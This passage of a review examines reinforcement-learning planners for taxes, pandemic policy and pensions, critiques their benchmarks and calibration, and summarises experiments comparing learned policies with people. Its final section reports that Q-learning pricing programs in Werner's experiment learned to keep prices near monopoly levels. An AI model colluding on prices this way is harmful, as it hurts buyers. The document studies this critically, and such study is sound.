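dollars. The best tax is 50 dollars, which raises 1,250 dollars. A planner that treated the untaxed harvest of 50 tonnes as fixed would expect every extra dollar of tax to raise another 50 dollars. It would keep increasing the tax until, at 100 dollars, nobody grew any wheat.

Independent learning can lead to this mistake because the planner treats the growers as part of a fixed environment. But if the growers' policies take the tax as an input and have been trained under many different taxes, the growers respond as soon as the planner tries a new one, and the planner's reward reflects that response. If the growers can't observe the tax, they adjust only after further training, so the planner's reward at first reflects only the extra revenue.

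### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known example of two-level learning. Four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. Building a house uses one unit of each material and earns the agent between 10 and 30 coins, depending on its skill. An agent's reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort.

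Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of a year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the simulator divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can observe what agents earn and own, but not how skilled they are.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two objectives. One was the agents' average reward, weighted toward those with low incomes. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is based on the Gini index but reversed, so that 1 means all agents own the same amount. Under the second objective, a tax that raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 is worthwhile if it reduces total income by less than a sixth.

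The researchers trained in stages, as Curry and colleagues later did. They started without taxes and gradually increased the cost of effort, then introduced taxes with a maximum rate that rose gradually from 10%. The planner set almost random rates at first, so that the agents learned to respond to many different taxes before it began to optimise them. This stage lasted a billion steps, or about ten million simulated tax years.

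In the main world with four agents, the learned taxes scored over 12% higher on equality times productivity than taxes from a well-known economic formula, and over 8% higher on the weighted average reward. With ten agents, the gains were 8.6% and 2%.

Unlike most real income taxes, the learned tax in the four-agent world had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with low rates just below and just above that range. Under such a schedule, an agent can reduce its tax by earning more in some years and less in others. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else. An agent that earns 160 coins every year pays 128 coins in tax over two years. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, it pays only 80.

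High earners in the simulation learned to shift income between years in this way, but not under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax. Its rates rise with income, so earning everything in one year increases the tax bill. Shifting income is also harder for real taxpayers than for the agents, because real taxpayers have to pay for food and rent even in a year when they earn nothing.

### A formula for a simpler economy

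The formula in the comparison comes from the economist Emmanuel Saez, who published it in 2001. It sets the tax rate at a given income to

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

Here G is the value society places on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The number a is larger when few people earn much more than that income. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If G is 0.2 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

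In the four-agent world, Zheng and colleagues got an elasticity of about 0.87 from a standard statistical estimate, but they used a value of about 3 because the formula produced the best results with it. This gave the formula an advantage, since a real government could not try out a range of elasticities and keep the best.

They also tested two-level learning in an economy that fits the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 agents decided once how much to work, and nobody's choice affected anyone else's. The learned taxes were very similar to the formula's, and welfare did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the method can find the best tax in a simple case.

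The gathering and building world breaks those assumptions. When the tax on high incomes rises, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices for both fall, so gatherers earn less even though they don't pay the higher rate. The formula ignores this effect, and the 12% gain shows that the formula is not the best rule in this world. The gain doesn't measure how far the formula is from the best tax in a real economy, where these side effects could be larger or smaller. With four agents, one builder's purchases can change the price of wood, but in a national economy many high earners would have to change their purchases to have that effect.

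Other differences between the two methods may have contributed to the gain. The learned planner received data on each agent's possessions and last year's income and could change the rates every year in response, while the formula used only the recent distribution of incomes. Comparing the planner with the best fixed set of rates would have shown how much of the gain came from changing the rates each year. The agents also had the same skills in every simulation, and the researchers measured welfare at the end of training instead of with a new population, so the tax may suit these agents better than others.

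Zheng and colleagues trained a new planner for each of six worlds, and the best taxes differed in ways they could not explain intuitively. They present this as evidence that the method is adaptable. It also suggests that a tax designed for a slightly wrong world could be a poor choice in the right one. They warn that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies". (An earlier paper on the system, *The AI Economist* (2020), also reports a trial with people.)

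A learned planner can look good for similar reasons in other markets. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set fish prices while each fishing boat learned separately how much to catch. When fish were scarce, the planner's prices preserved stocks much better than competitive equilibrium prices. But equilibrium prices don't reflect the harm each catch does to future catches, so they are not difficult to improve on. Comparing the planner with a catch limit or a tax on fishing would be a harder test.

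### Pandemic restrictions and payments

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to Covid-19 in the United States. The followers were the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which chose how strict to make its restrictions. The planner was the federal government, which chose a daily payment of up to 55 dollars per person. Every government cared about both deaths and economic output, and the researchers weighted the two so that each government's real decisions looked as good as possible.

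In the simulation, federal welfare was 4.7% higher with the learned decisions than with the real ones. The simulated states imposed stricter rules early on and relaxed them sooner, which led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. The federal government paid out 35 billion dollars on average, compared with 630 billion in reality.

The model assumes that the pandemic and unemployment affect everyone in a state equally, so money does no extra good when it reaches someone who has lost their job. This leaves out one of the main reasons for the real payments, so the model doesn't show that they were far too large. The simulated government used payments mainly to encourage states to be stricter. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight it gave to health relative to the economy, its payments rose from 35 billion to 4.4 trillion dollars.

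The learned decisions also benefited from hindsight, because they started in March 2020 but the simulator was fitted to data from the whole year. Unlike the simulated governments, the public could not learn, because the simulator used a fixed formula for how restrictions affect infections. A second lockdown therefore worked as well as the first, even if people would have tired of the rules by then. Trott and colleagues acknowledge these limits and write that they "do not endorse using the AI policies learned in this simulation" for real decisions.

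### Larger populations and more kinds of government

Later researchers replaced the grid world with models closer to those economists use. *TaxAI* (2023) simulates households whose productivity changes at random and who choose how much to work and save. It compares seven MARL algorithms with two conventional ways of setting taxes.

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this simulator to test a method for large populations. Rawat explains that a one-off Stackelberg game cannot represent households that keep responding to a tax over many periods, so the method uses a multi-period game. Households share one policy, and the program represents them by their overall distribution, as in the mean-field limit. The program trains households towards a best response to the current tax, adjusts the tax, and repeats both steps.

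This alternation greatly reduced exploitability, which, like regret, is zero in equilibrium. With 1,000 households, Mi and colleagues measured an exploitability of 0.02 for the full method and 1.2 when the planner and households learned without taking turns.

The comparison with other taxes is much less convincing. With 1,000 households, GDP per person was nearly 80 million times higher under the learned tax than under the 2022 US federal tax. The simulated economy lasted the maximum 300 years under the learned tax but collapsed after one year under the US tax. The real US economy has not collapsed under its tax system, so something is wrong with the simulator or with how it represents that system. With 100 households, the economy lasted about 290 years under the same US tax, and it is hard to see why a larger population should make a tax so much more destructive.

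Mi and colleagues also replaced some of the trained households with ones that imitated real data. GDP per person was higher when more households used the learned policy, and the researchers conclude that the government should encourage people to adopt it. A government might instead conclude that the learned tax worked least well on the households that behaved most like real people.

*EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than 25 questions about taxes, pensions, interest rates and competition. In the main experiments, the households copied behaviour from a 2022 US survey. A pension authority trained by reinforcement learning kept the pension fund going for 165 years, nearly 100 years longer than a fixed retirement age of 67 did. The households never retrained, though, so they could not learn to save less when they expected to retire later.

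The researchers also compared 33 ways of running the government. The table shows some of them relative to an economy where the only active authority is a central bank that follows the Taylor rule, a standard formula for setting interest rates.

| Taxes | Pensions | Interest rates | Years survived | GDP | Work | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Taylor rule | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
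| Learned | Learned | Learned | 5 | 6 | 97 | 0 | −7 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 7 | 9 | 71 | 4 | 7 |
| Saez formula | Learned | Learned | 79 | 113 | 127 | 50 | 94 |
| Saez formula | Learned | Language model | 78 | 132 | 129 | 99 | 93 |

When reinforcement learning controlled all three authorities, the economy collapsed within five years. Mi and colleagues conclude that combining learning with economic formulas works best, with the highest GDP and welfare. The table supports this for GDP but not for welfare. In the last row, people worked 29% more than under the Taylor rule alone, consumed slightly less and had 7% lower welfare.

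*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) presents the group's newest system, which again copies household behaviour from survey data and holds it fixed. A language model used the system to try out tax plans before choosing one. In a test with a pandemic-like shock, simulated GDP was about 10% higher than when the model chose without trying out plans first. Because this GDP is also simulated, part of the gain may come from choosing plans that suit the simulator. The researchers state that their comparisons of government policies do not identify real-world causal effects.

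### Do retrained agents escape the Lucas critique?

A simulation whose agents copy real households is more realistic under existing government policies, but it may mispredict the effects of a reform because people may change their behavior in response, a problem known as the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist avoids this problem because its agents adapt to each new tax.

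The claim is partly right. Suppose an economist has only seen wheat growers sell 50 tonnes. A model that assumes they will always sell that amount predicts that a tax of 10 dollars per tonne will raise 500 dollars. Simulated growers retrained under the tax would learn that selling 45 tonnes is more profitable, so the simulation would correctly predict 450 dollars.

Now suppose the growers could also sell wheat in the next town, where the price is always 48 dollars per tonne and there is no tax. Without a tax at home, nobody does this, because the local price is 50 dollars. Past data therefore show no such sales, and a modeller could easily leave the option out. But with a tax of 10 dollars per tonne, the growers will sell at home only if they keep at least 48 dollars per tonne after tax. The local price rises to 58 dollars, local sales fall to 42 tonnes, and the tax raises 420 dollars. Retraining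 the agents would not reveal this in a simulator that leaves out the second town.

Agents in the AI Economist can move, gather, trade, build or do nothing, but they cannot leave the country, hide income or lobby for a lower tax. Their preferences also stay the same, whereas real people might become less willing to work or to report their income honestly under a tax they consider unfair.

The simulations also fix what each household can observe. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a household in TaxAI observes its own productivity and assets, along with averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50%. Real households might respond to a major reform by following the news more closely or hiring an accountant. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that people who notice a government departing from its usual behaviour will also change their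 beliefs about what it will do next. It cites an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the Lucas critique may not apply to small changes, because the public takes a long time to notice them. That argument does not cover a planner that proposes an entirely new tax schedule.

A simulation's parameters can depend on past government policies. Zheng and colleagues chose skills and effort costs so that incomes would roughly match the US distribution in 2018. If the tax system at the time influenced which careers people trained for, the simulation treats that influence as a permanent difference in skill.

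The learning algorithm also stays fixed. The simulated agents practised for millions of tax years under a wide range of rates, while real taxpayers may take years to understand a single reform, or may never find the best response to it.

Retraining therefore improves on fixed rules, but it leaves learning agents with much the same limitation as standard economic models. Both let behaviour change but assume that a reform will not affect people's preferences or the options available to them.

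*ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general way to let agents adapt. An outer layer adjusts the settings of the simulation, and agents in an inner layer observe those settings and learn to respond. The settings can be tax rates or characteristics of the agents themselves. In one example, the outer layer adjusted how rational the agents were until their prices matched those from a laboratory market with human participants. This lets the modeller estimate the agents' rationality from data instead of assuming it.

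Evans and colleagues say that this joint adaptation addresses the Lucas critique. But a level of rationality estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, since people may think harder about a tax when more money is at stake. A stronger test would be to fit the model to data from before a real reform and predict how people behaved afterwards. None of the four examples in *ADAGE* does this. In its tax example, the learned tax improved welfare compared with no taxes. An economy without taxes may be a weak benchmark, because the example builds on TaxAI, where Mi and colleagues found that such an economy lasted only about a year.

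### How a high score can lead to bad advice

A planner can recommend a harmful tax if it finishes learning before the taxpayers do. Suppose the wheat growers have learned only half of their response, so they sell 50 − t/4 tonnes at a tax of t dollars a tonne. The planner would choose a tax of 100 dollars a tonne, which would raise 2,500 dollars at that level of sales. Once the growers had fully adapted, they would stop growing wheat and the tax would raise nothing. Researchers can check for this by fixing the tax and continuing to train the other agents, as Curry and colleagues did in their economy of consumers and firms.

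Errors in the simulator are harder to detect. A planner trained in the wheat town without the neighbouring market would choose a tax of 50 dollars, with a predicted revenue of 1,250 dollars. In reality, the local price would rise to 98 dollars, the growers would sell only 2 tonnes in town, and the tax would raise only 100 dollars. The simulator's error is small at a tax of 10 dollars but very large at the tax the planner chose.

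Optimisation tends to make a simulator's errors worse, because a tax can score highest either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. Suppose 100 possible taxes are all equally good, with a true score of 100, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring tax will typically appear about 12% better than it is.

A simulated reform can also seem to have an effect when the agents have just reached a different equilibrium. In the stag hunt, seven runs in eight ended with both hunters choosing hare. If a researcher trains the hunters once before and once after a reform that changes nothing, the two runs will end in different equilibria about 22% of the time. Starting the second run from the policies learned in the first would be more realistic, since people begin a reform with their existing habits. But the result could depend on how quickly each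 agent learns.

Comparing economies only after everyone has adapted leaves out what people lose while adapting. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models as both taxpayers and planner, acknowledges that its workers have fixed skills and adjust their work immediately within each tax year. Real workers may need to retrain or move house. Suppose a reform lowers welfare by 3% a year for ten years and raises it by 1% a year from then on. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the losses outweigh the gains, but comparing the economy before the reform with the economy long after it would show only an improvement.

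People disagree about what a government should maximise, and no training method can settle that disagreement. In the AI Economist, the Saez formula always scored higher than the US-style tax on the weighted average reward, but the US-style tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. In the pandemic simulation, changing the weight on health raised the payment programme from 35 billion dollars to 4.4 trillion.

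### Making the advice safer

Researchers can repeat training with many random seeds to see whether a recommendation depends on luck. Zheng and colleagues used ten seeds in their main worlds and five in the others, and most of their gains were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the gains are repeatable in those worlds, though all the runs could contain the same mistake.

Researchers can look for such mistakes by changing the simulator and checking whether the advice still works. Trott and colleagues varied how strongly restrictions affected unemployment and infections. The learned decisions still beat the real ones in most cases, but not when the effects differed greatly from the original estimates. The test covered errors in those two numbers. It could not show what would happen if infections spread across state borders or the public grew tired of the rules, because the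 model included neither. A tougher test would use a program to search for plausible changes that make the recommended policy perform worst.

Simple rules are also easier to check than neural networks. Trott and colleagues used a rule whose weights they could read directly, and found that it relaxed restrictions as time passed, even if infections and vaccinations stayed the same. They suggest that a user might want to remove this feature, which could have gone unnoticed in a neural network.

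A planner can also report a range of results instead of a single best answer. If the wheat town's government is unsure whether growers can sell elsewhere, it could compare several taxes in both cases.

| Tax per tonne | Revenue if growers can sell only in town | Revenue if they can also sell elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dollars | 800 | 640 |
| 26 dollars | 962 | 676 |
| 50 dollars | 1,250 | 100 |

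A tax of 26 dollars gives up some revenue if there is no other market, but avoids disaster if there is one. Policy designers can only take this precaution if they have considered that another market might exist.

The evidence for all these safeguards comes from simulations, so how much they would improve a real government's decisions is unknown. Trott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that policymakers had not widely adopted machine learning methods, including reinforcement learning and AI-driven simulations. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have since published research papers on reinforcement learning and monetary policy, but this does not mean that either bank uses the method to set interest rates.

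## Matching simulated economies to data

Researchers can compare a simulated economy with a real one in several ways, some much stricter than others. The least strict is to check that the simulation reproduces broad patterns, which economists call stylised facts, such as people buying less of a good when its price rises. A stricter test is calibration, which means adjusting the simulation's parameters until its results match particular numbers in the data. The strictest is to predict data not used in the fitting, including how people respond to a new tax.

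### Broad patterns

In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) checked two stylised facts in a small economy with a technology firm and a farm. The economy is much the same as the one they used to compare PSRO with independent learning.

After training, the technology firm charged more than the farm and sold less, which the researchers take as confirmation of the law of demand. But the law describes how demand for one good changes when only its price changes, and these two firms differ in other ways. With 1,000 hours of ordinary labour, the farm produces 1,000 units and the technology firm produces 100. Households cannot buy more than a firm has in stock, so the technology firm might have sold less because it sometimes ran out. A better test would raise one firm's price, hold everything else fixed, and record how much households tried to buy.

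The other stylised fact was that central banks raise interest rates when inflation is high. Dwarakanath and colleagues took one set of observations and measured how each number in it affected the simulated central bank's chosen rate. The recent rise in prices pushed the rate up. The bank had learned a sensible response, but this was to be expected because its reward falls as inflation moves away from 2%.

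A realistic average wage would be even weaker evidence. Firms in this simulator choose among five hourly wages centred on average US earnings of 32.06 dollars, so a firm picking at random would pay that much on average.

### Patterns that need no optimisation

The banana farmers who always spent the same amount on apples had a downward-sloping demand curve without making any decisions. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand also slopes downward when consumers choose at random. Suppose each household has 60 dollars for bread and cheese, and every combination that uses up the money is equally likely. On average, households buy 15 loaves at 2 dollars each but only 10 at 3 dollars. Peck (2006) explains in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* that they would still buy less bread if they were compensated for the higher price. An extra 15 dollars would let them afford what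 they bought on average before, but they would buy only 12.5 loaves on average. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used this random consumer as an alternative to rational choice.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) found something similar for a whole market. Six programs bought and six sold. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer had a private value. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and 200 dollars, buyers bid a random price between zero and their value, and they traded when a bid met an ask. The programs could not make a loss, but they had no memory and did not learn or try to increase their profits.

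Supply and demand predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that prices converged close to this range and that the programs achieved around 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same share as business students achieved in the same market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result, and found many bugs but none that changed it.

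The rule against losses accounts for much of the market's efficiency. A seller whose unit costs 34 dollars asks for less than 84 dollars about 30% of the time. That share falls to 8% if the unit costs 74 dollars, and to zero if it costs more than 84. Low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade first, as do buyers with high values, which is what an efficient market requires.

The trading rules also affect how much random traders gain. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, repeated Gode and Sunder's experiment with 200 random traders. When all outstanding offers were cancelled after each trade, as in Gode and Sunder's market, and everyone could make new ones, traders achieved 91% of the possible gains on average. When offers stayed in place and each trader could make only one, the average fell to 50%. LiCalzi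 and colleagues also cite markets in which people do far better than random traders.

Learning agents that reach 99% efficiency in a market like Gode and Sunder's have done no better than programs that bid at random. A researcher can find out which results depend on learning by running the same simulation with random agents. Some results will differ between the two. Prices in Gode and Sunder's market, for example, varied more with random programs than with students, so the size of price swings is better evidence about the traders than efficiency is.

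### One parameter and one number

In the Krusell-Smith economy, where households differ only in their luck with jobs, learning agents end up far more equal than people in any rich country. Montagnani and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving households different returns on their savings. Each household's return was proportional to a fixed number κ, drawn at random with an average of 1 and a spread set by a parameter σ. The researchers tried eleven values of σ from 0 to 0.5, with ten training runs of 200 households for each. All 110 runs took about two hours.

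The Gini index of wealth rose from 0.20 when every household earned the same return to 0.72 when σ was about 0.4, and then levelled off. Most rich countries have a wealth Gini between 0.6 and 0.8. The poorest 80% of households owned 70% of the capital when σ was 0 and less than 20% when it was 0.5.

This shows that unequal returns are enough to produce realistic inequality in this model, which luck with jobs did not produce. But the researchers could have matched almost any Gini between 0.20 and 0.72 by varying σ, so the match does not show that unequal returns cause real wealth inequality. Households that differed in patience would also accumulate different amounts, and a suitable spread of patience might produce the same Gini. A tax on savings could affect that economy quite differently from one with unequal returns.

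Very different distributions can also have the same Gini. The Gini is 0.72 if the richest 20% of households share 92% of the wealth equally and the rest share the remaining 8% equally. It is also 0.72 if the richest 1% share 73% equally and the rest share the remaining 27% equally. A government that wanted to tax large fortunes would need to know which distribution it had.

The Gini does not determine σ either, because it hardly changes between σ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5, but the spread of returns widens. A household at the 95th percentile of returns earns about 3.7 times as much on each dollar, before depreciation, as one at the 5th percentile when σ is 0.4, and 5.2 times as much when σ is 0.5. Montagnani and colleagues describe the simulated returns as plausible but do not compare them numerically with real ones. Economists have measured how returns vary between households, so such a comparison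 would be a useful further test.

Calibration can also hide errors in learning. If badly trained households saved in a way that made the Gini 0.05 too low, a researcher would choose a higher σ to compensate, and the final match would look just as good.

### Fitting how people make decisions

Researchers can also calibrate how well the agents make decisions. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a habit, which assigns a probability q(a) to each action a. The agent can learn to use different probabilities π(a), but doing so costs effort. It maximises

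reward − λ × Σ π(a) × log( π(a) / q(a) )

The sum is zero if the agent follows its habit and grows as the agent departs from it. An agent with λ close to zero maximises its reward, and one with a very large λ never departs from its habit. Agents differ in λ, but the researchers fit only its average and spread, so the model has two parameters however many agents there are.

They fitted these agents to laboratory experiments with students. In one experiment, two retailers order from a supplier that has 90 units, and each can sell 50. The supplier divides its stock in proportion to the orders, which cannot exceed 100. A retailer that orders 70 while the other orders 100 receives 37 units, so in the Nash equilibrium both order 100 and receive 45. Ordinary MARL agents learned to order 100, but the students mostly ordered between 60 and 80.

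The table shows the errors in predicting behaviour or prices in each experiment. Lower numbers are better.

| Experiment | Equilibrium theory | Ordinary MARL | Fitted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Cournot market, two firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Cournot market, three firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Price forecasting | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Ordinary MARL agents came close to the equilibrium, so their predictions were about as wrong as the theory's. In the Cournot markets, students chose the equilibrium output more often than any other, but in at most a fifth of their decisions. In the forecasting experiment, equilibrium theory often got the average price right but predicted much smaller price swings than the students produced.

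Evans and Ganesh repeatedly fitted the agents to half of the data and tested them on the other half. This guards against fitting noise, but both halves came from the same experiment with the same rules. Fitting the agents to the two-firm market and then predicting the three-firm one would be a harder test, and closer to the kind of prediction a government needs when it changes the rules.

The students also favoured round numbers. In the two-firm market, many chose to produce 15 or 25 units, although the rewards gave them no reason to prefer these amounts. Evans and Ganesh could reproduce these peaks by giving the agents a habit of choosing multiples of five, but they left this version out of the table's comparison because they had added the habit after seeing the data. This was sensible, because a researcher who can choose any habit can fit any data. For example, setting q(a) to the observed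 frequencies and making λ very large would match the data perfectly without explaining the students' choices.

### Predicting new data

The households in the Economic World Model of Mi and colleagues imitate data from a large US spending survey instead of maximising a reward. A neural network was trained on interviews from 2014 to 2018 and tested on interviews from 2020 to 2024. It takes a household's spending or working hours at an earlier interview and predicts how much they will change.

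The predicted and actual distributions of consumption in the test years overlapped by 94.9%. To calculate this, the researchers divided consumption into ranges, took the smaller of the predicted and actual shares of households in each range, and added them up. Shuffling the predictions among households would not change the overlap, so it does not measure how accurate the predictions are for individual households. Much of the overlap may also come from the earlier interviews, because the distribution of spending changes slowly. The paper does not report how well a forecast of no change would have done.

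By the paper's figures, a forecast that added the same average change to every household's earlier spending would have had a typical error of about 0.62 standard deviations of consumption, compared with 0.55 for the network. This means that the network explained roughly 22% of the variation in how households' spending changed. For working hours, it explained about 11%. The predicted and actual distributions of hours overlapped by only 78%, partly because 24% of people in the test data did not work at all and the network predicted this for just 7%.

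The network also overestimated how much households cut spending when their income fell, an error that matters more for tax policy. It predicted that their median spending would fall by about 7.5%, but the actual fall was about 3%. A simulated tax rise could therefore reduce spending by too much.

To forecast the whole economy, Mi and colleagues combined the household network with standard equations for production, saving and government debt. They tried 512 sets of parameters and kept the one that best matched US data for 2015 to 2019. Its error was lower than that of the initial parameters by 45% in the simulations used for the search, 33% in fresh simulations of the same years, and 17% in 2020 to 2025. Part of the 45% improvement came from fitting random features of the simulations used for the search, and part of the remaining improvement did not carry over to later years.

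The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the real figures, but these quantities change little in a year. US output grew by a little under 3% in both 2023 and 2024, so a forecast that repeated the previous year's growth would also have been well within 0.8% for output. Mi and colleagues do not report such a baseline. They compare their model with their own version of a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler. Starting from 2014 and forecasting 2020 to 2024, their model was closer on the level of output, with a typical error of about 2.5% against 3.7% for the Gertler model. It was no better at predicting growth, with an error of 2.71 percentage points against 2.66.

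Neither model predicted the 2020 recession, but nobody could have foreseen the pandemic from 2014 data. A more informative test is to add the shock and see how the simulated economy responds. When Mi and colleagues cut working hours in 2020 to 92% of what households had planned, output fell by 3.3%. After they removed the cut, output grew by 5.2% in 2021, close to the real 6.1%, but consumption grew by only 3.1%, compared with 8.5% in reality. The recovery in hours was partly automatic, since the researchers had lifted the restriction themselves.

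None of these tests covers a change in government policy. Mi and colleagues also simulated a government that borrows heavily for several years while keeping taxes lower. Both their model and Gertler's predicted that households would consume more at first, but output rose by 0.1% in theirs and fell by 0.5% in Gertler's. They acknowledge that no data exist to show which is right, since the United States did not follow this borrowing plan.

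### The same data, different responses to a tax

Two models that fit all the available data equally well can predict different effects from a new tax. Economists call this an identification problem because the data are not enough to identify which model is correct.

Suppose 73% of the workers in a town have full-time jobs of 40 hours a week, and the rest work 20 hours. Everyone earns 20 dollars an hour, so a full-time job pays an extra 400 dollars a week. Model the workers as Evans and Ganesh would, with no habit that favours either choice, and let v be the dollar value they place on the 20 extra hours of free time. Then

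odds of working full-time = e^((400 − v)/λ)

One researcher concludes that workers value the free time at 300 dollars and that λ is 100. Another concludes that they value it at 200 dollars but respond less to money, with a λ of 200. The exponent is 1 in both cases, so both models give odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. A third researcher thinks workers are following habit and would do the same at any wage.

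Now the government introduces a 25% tax on wages, which reduces the extra pay for full-time work to 300 dollars. The three models give very different forecasts.

| Model of the workers | Full-time before the tax | Full-time after the tax | Weekly revenue per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free time worth $300, λ = 100 | 73% | 50% | $150,000 |
| Free time worth $200, λ = 200 | 73% | 62% | $162,000 |
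| Habit only | 73% | 73% | $173,000 |

Surveying a million more workers at the same wage would not distinguish the three models, because all three predict the same answer. Retraining the agents under the tax would not distinguish them either, because each researcher would retrain a different set of agents and reproduce their own row of the table.

Researchers could use a past change in wages to tell the models apart. If the wage had risen to 25 dollars an hour, full-time work would have risen to 88% in the first model and 82% in the second, and stayed at 73% in the third. This works only if the wage rose for a reason unrelated to what workers want. If employers raised it because people had lost interest in full-time jobs, the workers' response would look smaller than it was. An experiment that sets wages at random avoids this problem. Researchers would also need to follow the workers long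 enough to see whether their habits change, since people who ignore a tax in its first month may adjust within a few years.

Another possibility is that every worker makes the best choice, but 27% of them value the free time at more than 400 dollars. In that case, the same people would work part-time every week. If workers instead choose afresh each week with the odds in the formula, each would work part-time about a quarter of the time. A single week's survey would look the same in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by following the same people over time.

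The wage change separates these models only because the researchers assumed a particular formula for how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without such assumptions, nobody can uniquely divide behaviour into what people want and how they try to get it. Neither observing people in many more situations nor choosing the simplest explanation solves the problem.

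This matters less for forecasting, because two explanations that predict the same behavior at every wage and under every tax also predict the same tax revenue. But they can still imply different things about whether people are better off. Workers who follow habit behave the same whether they value the 20 hours of free time at 100 dollars or at 700. If a law limited everyone to 20 hours of work a week, each full-time worker would lose 400 dollars in pay. That would leave them 300 dollars worse off if they value the free time at 100 dollars, and 300 dollars better off if they value it at 700.

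## Experiments that compare learned policies with people

Laboratory experiments can test learned policies more directly than economic data can, because researchers can have people play almost the same game as the agents. Errors in modelling the wider economy then cannot explain any differences between how people and agents behave.

### The tax game with online workers

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* tested a learned tax on US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four collected wood and stone and built houses, as the simulated agents had done. Workers played up to four games in random order, under the learned tax, the Saez formula, a US-style income tax and no tax. Each game lasted five minutes and had ten tax years of 30 seconds each. Workers received $5 plus a bonus that rose with their after-tax coins and fell with their effort. They earned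 an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

The researchers picked the learned tax from several that had done at least as well as the standard taxes in simulations, and kept its rates fixed. People produced less than the agents, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three without retraining the tax.

The learned tax did significantly better than no tax on equality times productivity, but not significantly better than the other two alternatives. It beat all three on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. The two results come from separate batches of games, with 58 and 57 workers, so neither confirms the other. In the first batch, the statistical test counted each worker as a separate observation, although all four players in a game share the same equality and productivity. This can make chance differences look significant. The researchers also dropped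 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or inactive players. But a tax that discouraged work could also push income below that limit, so this rule may exclude a tax's worst results.

People also blocked each other's access to wood and stone and trapped each other in corners, which the agents had not learned to do. This may be partly because the researchers removed trading after failing to design a usable interface for it. In the simulation, the least skilled agents made their living by selling materials to builders, and the learned tax improved on the Saez formula partly by encouraging this trade. The trial could not test that mechanism, but it does suggest that a learned tax can work reasonably well on people who behave differently from the agents it was designed for.

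### Pricing against people and programs

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner compares people with Q-learning programs in a simulated market. Two or three firms with no costs set whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. The monopoly price is therefore 4, and the one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium in which all firms charge 1.

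Werner recruited 313 participants through the University of Düsseldorf. They played three repeated games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new opponents each time, and earned 11.30 euros on average for about half an hour. In mixed markets they faced a frozen policy. Werner had selected it from simulations because it was profitable, close to a best response and able to recover after a price cut. The policy followed win-stay lose-shift: it charged 4 if all firms had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it charged 1. The table shows the average market price, which is the lowest price on offer.

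| Who set the prices | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

In Werner's experiment, two programs kept prices close to the monopoly level, well above the 2.84 that pairs of people reached in their last game. Replacing only one of the two people with a program made no significant difference. With three firms, people's average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, when it was not significantly different from the programs' price. With data from only the first game, programs would have seemed much better than people at colluding in three-firm markets.

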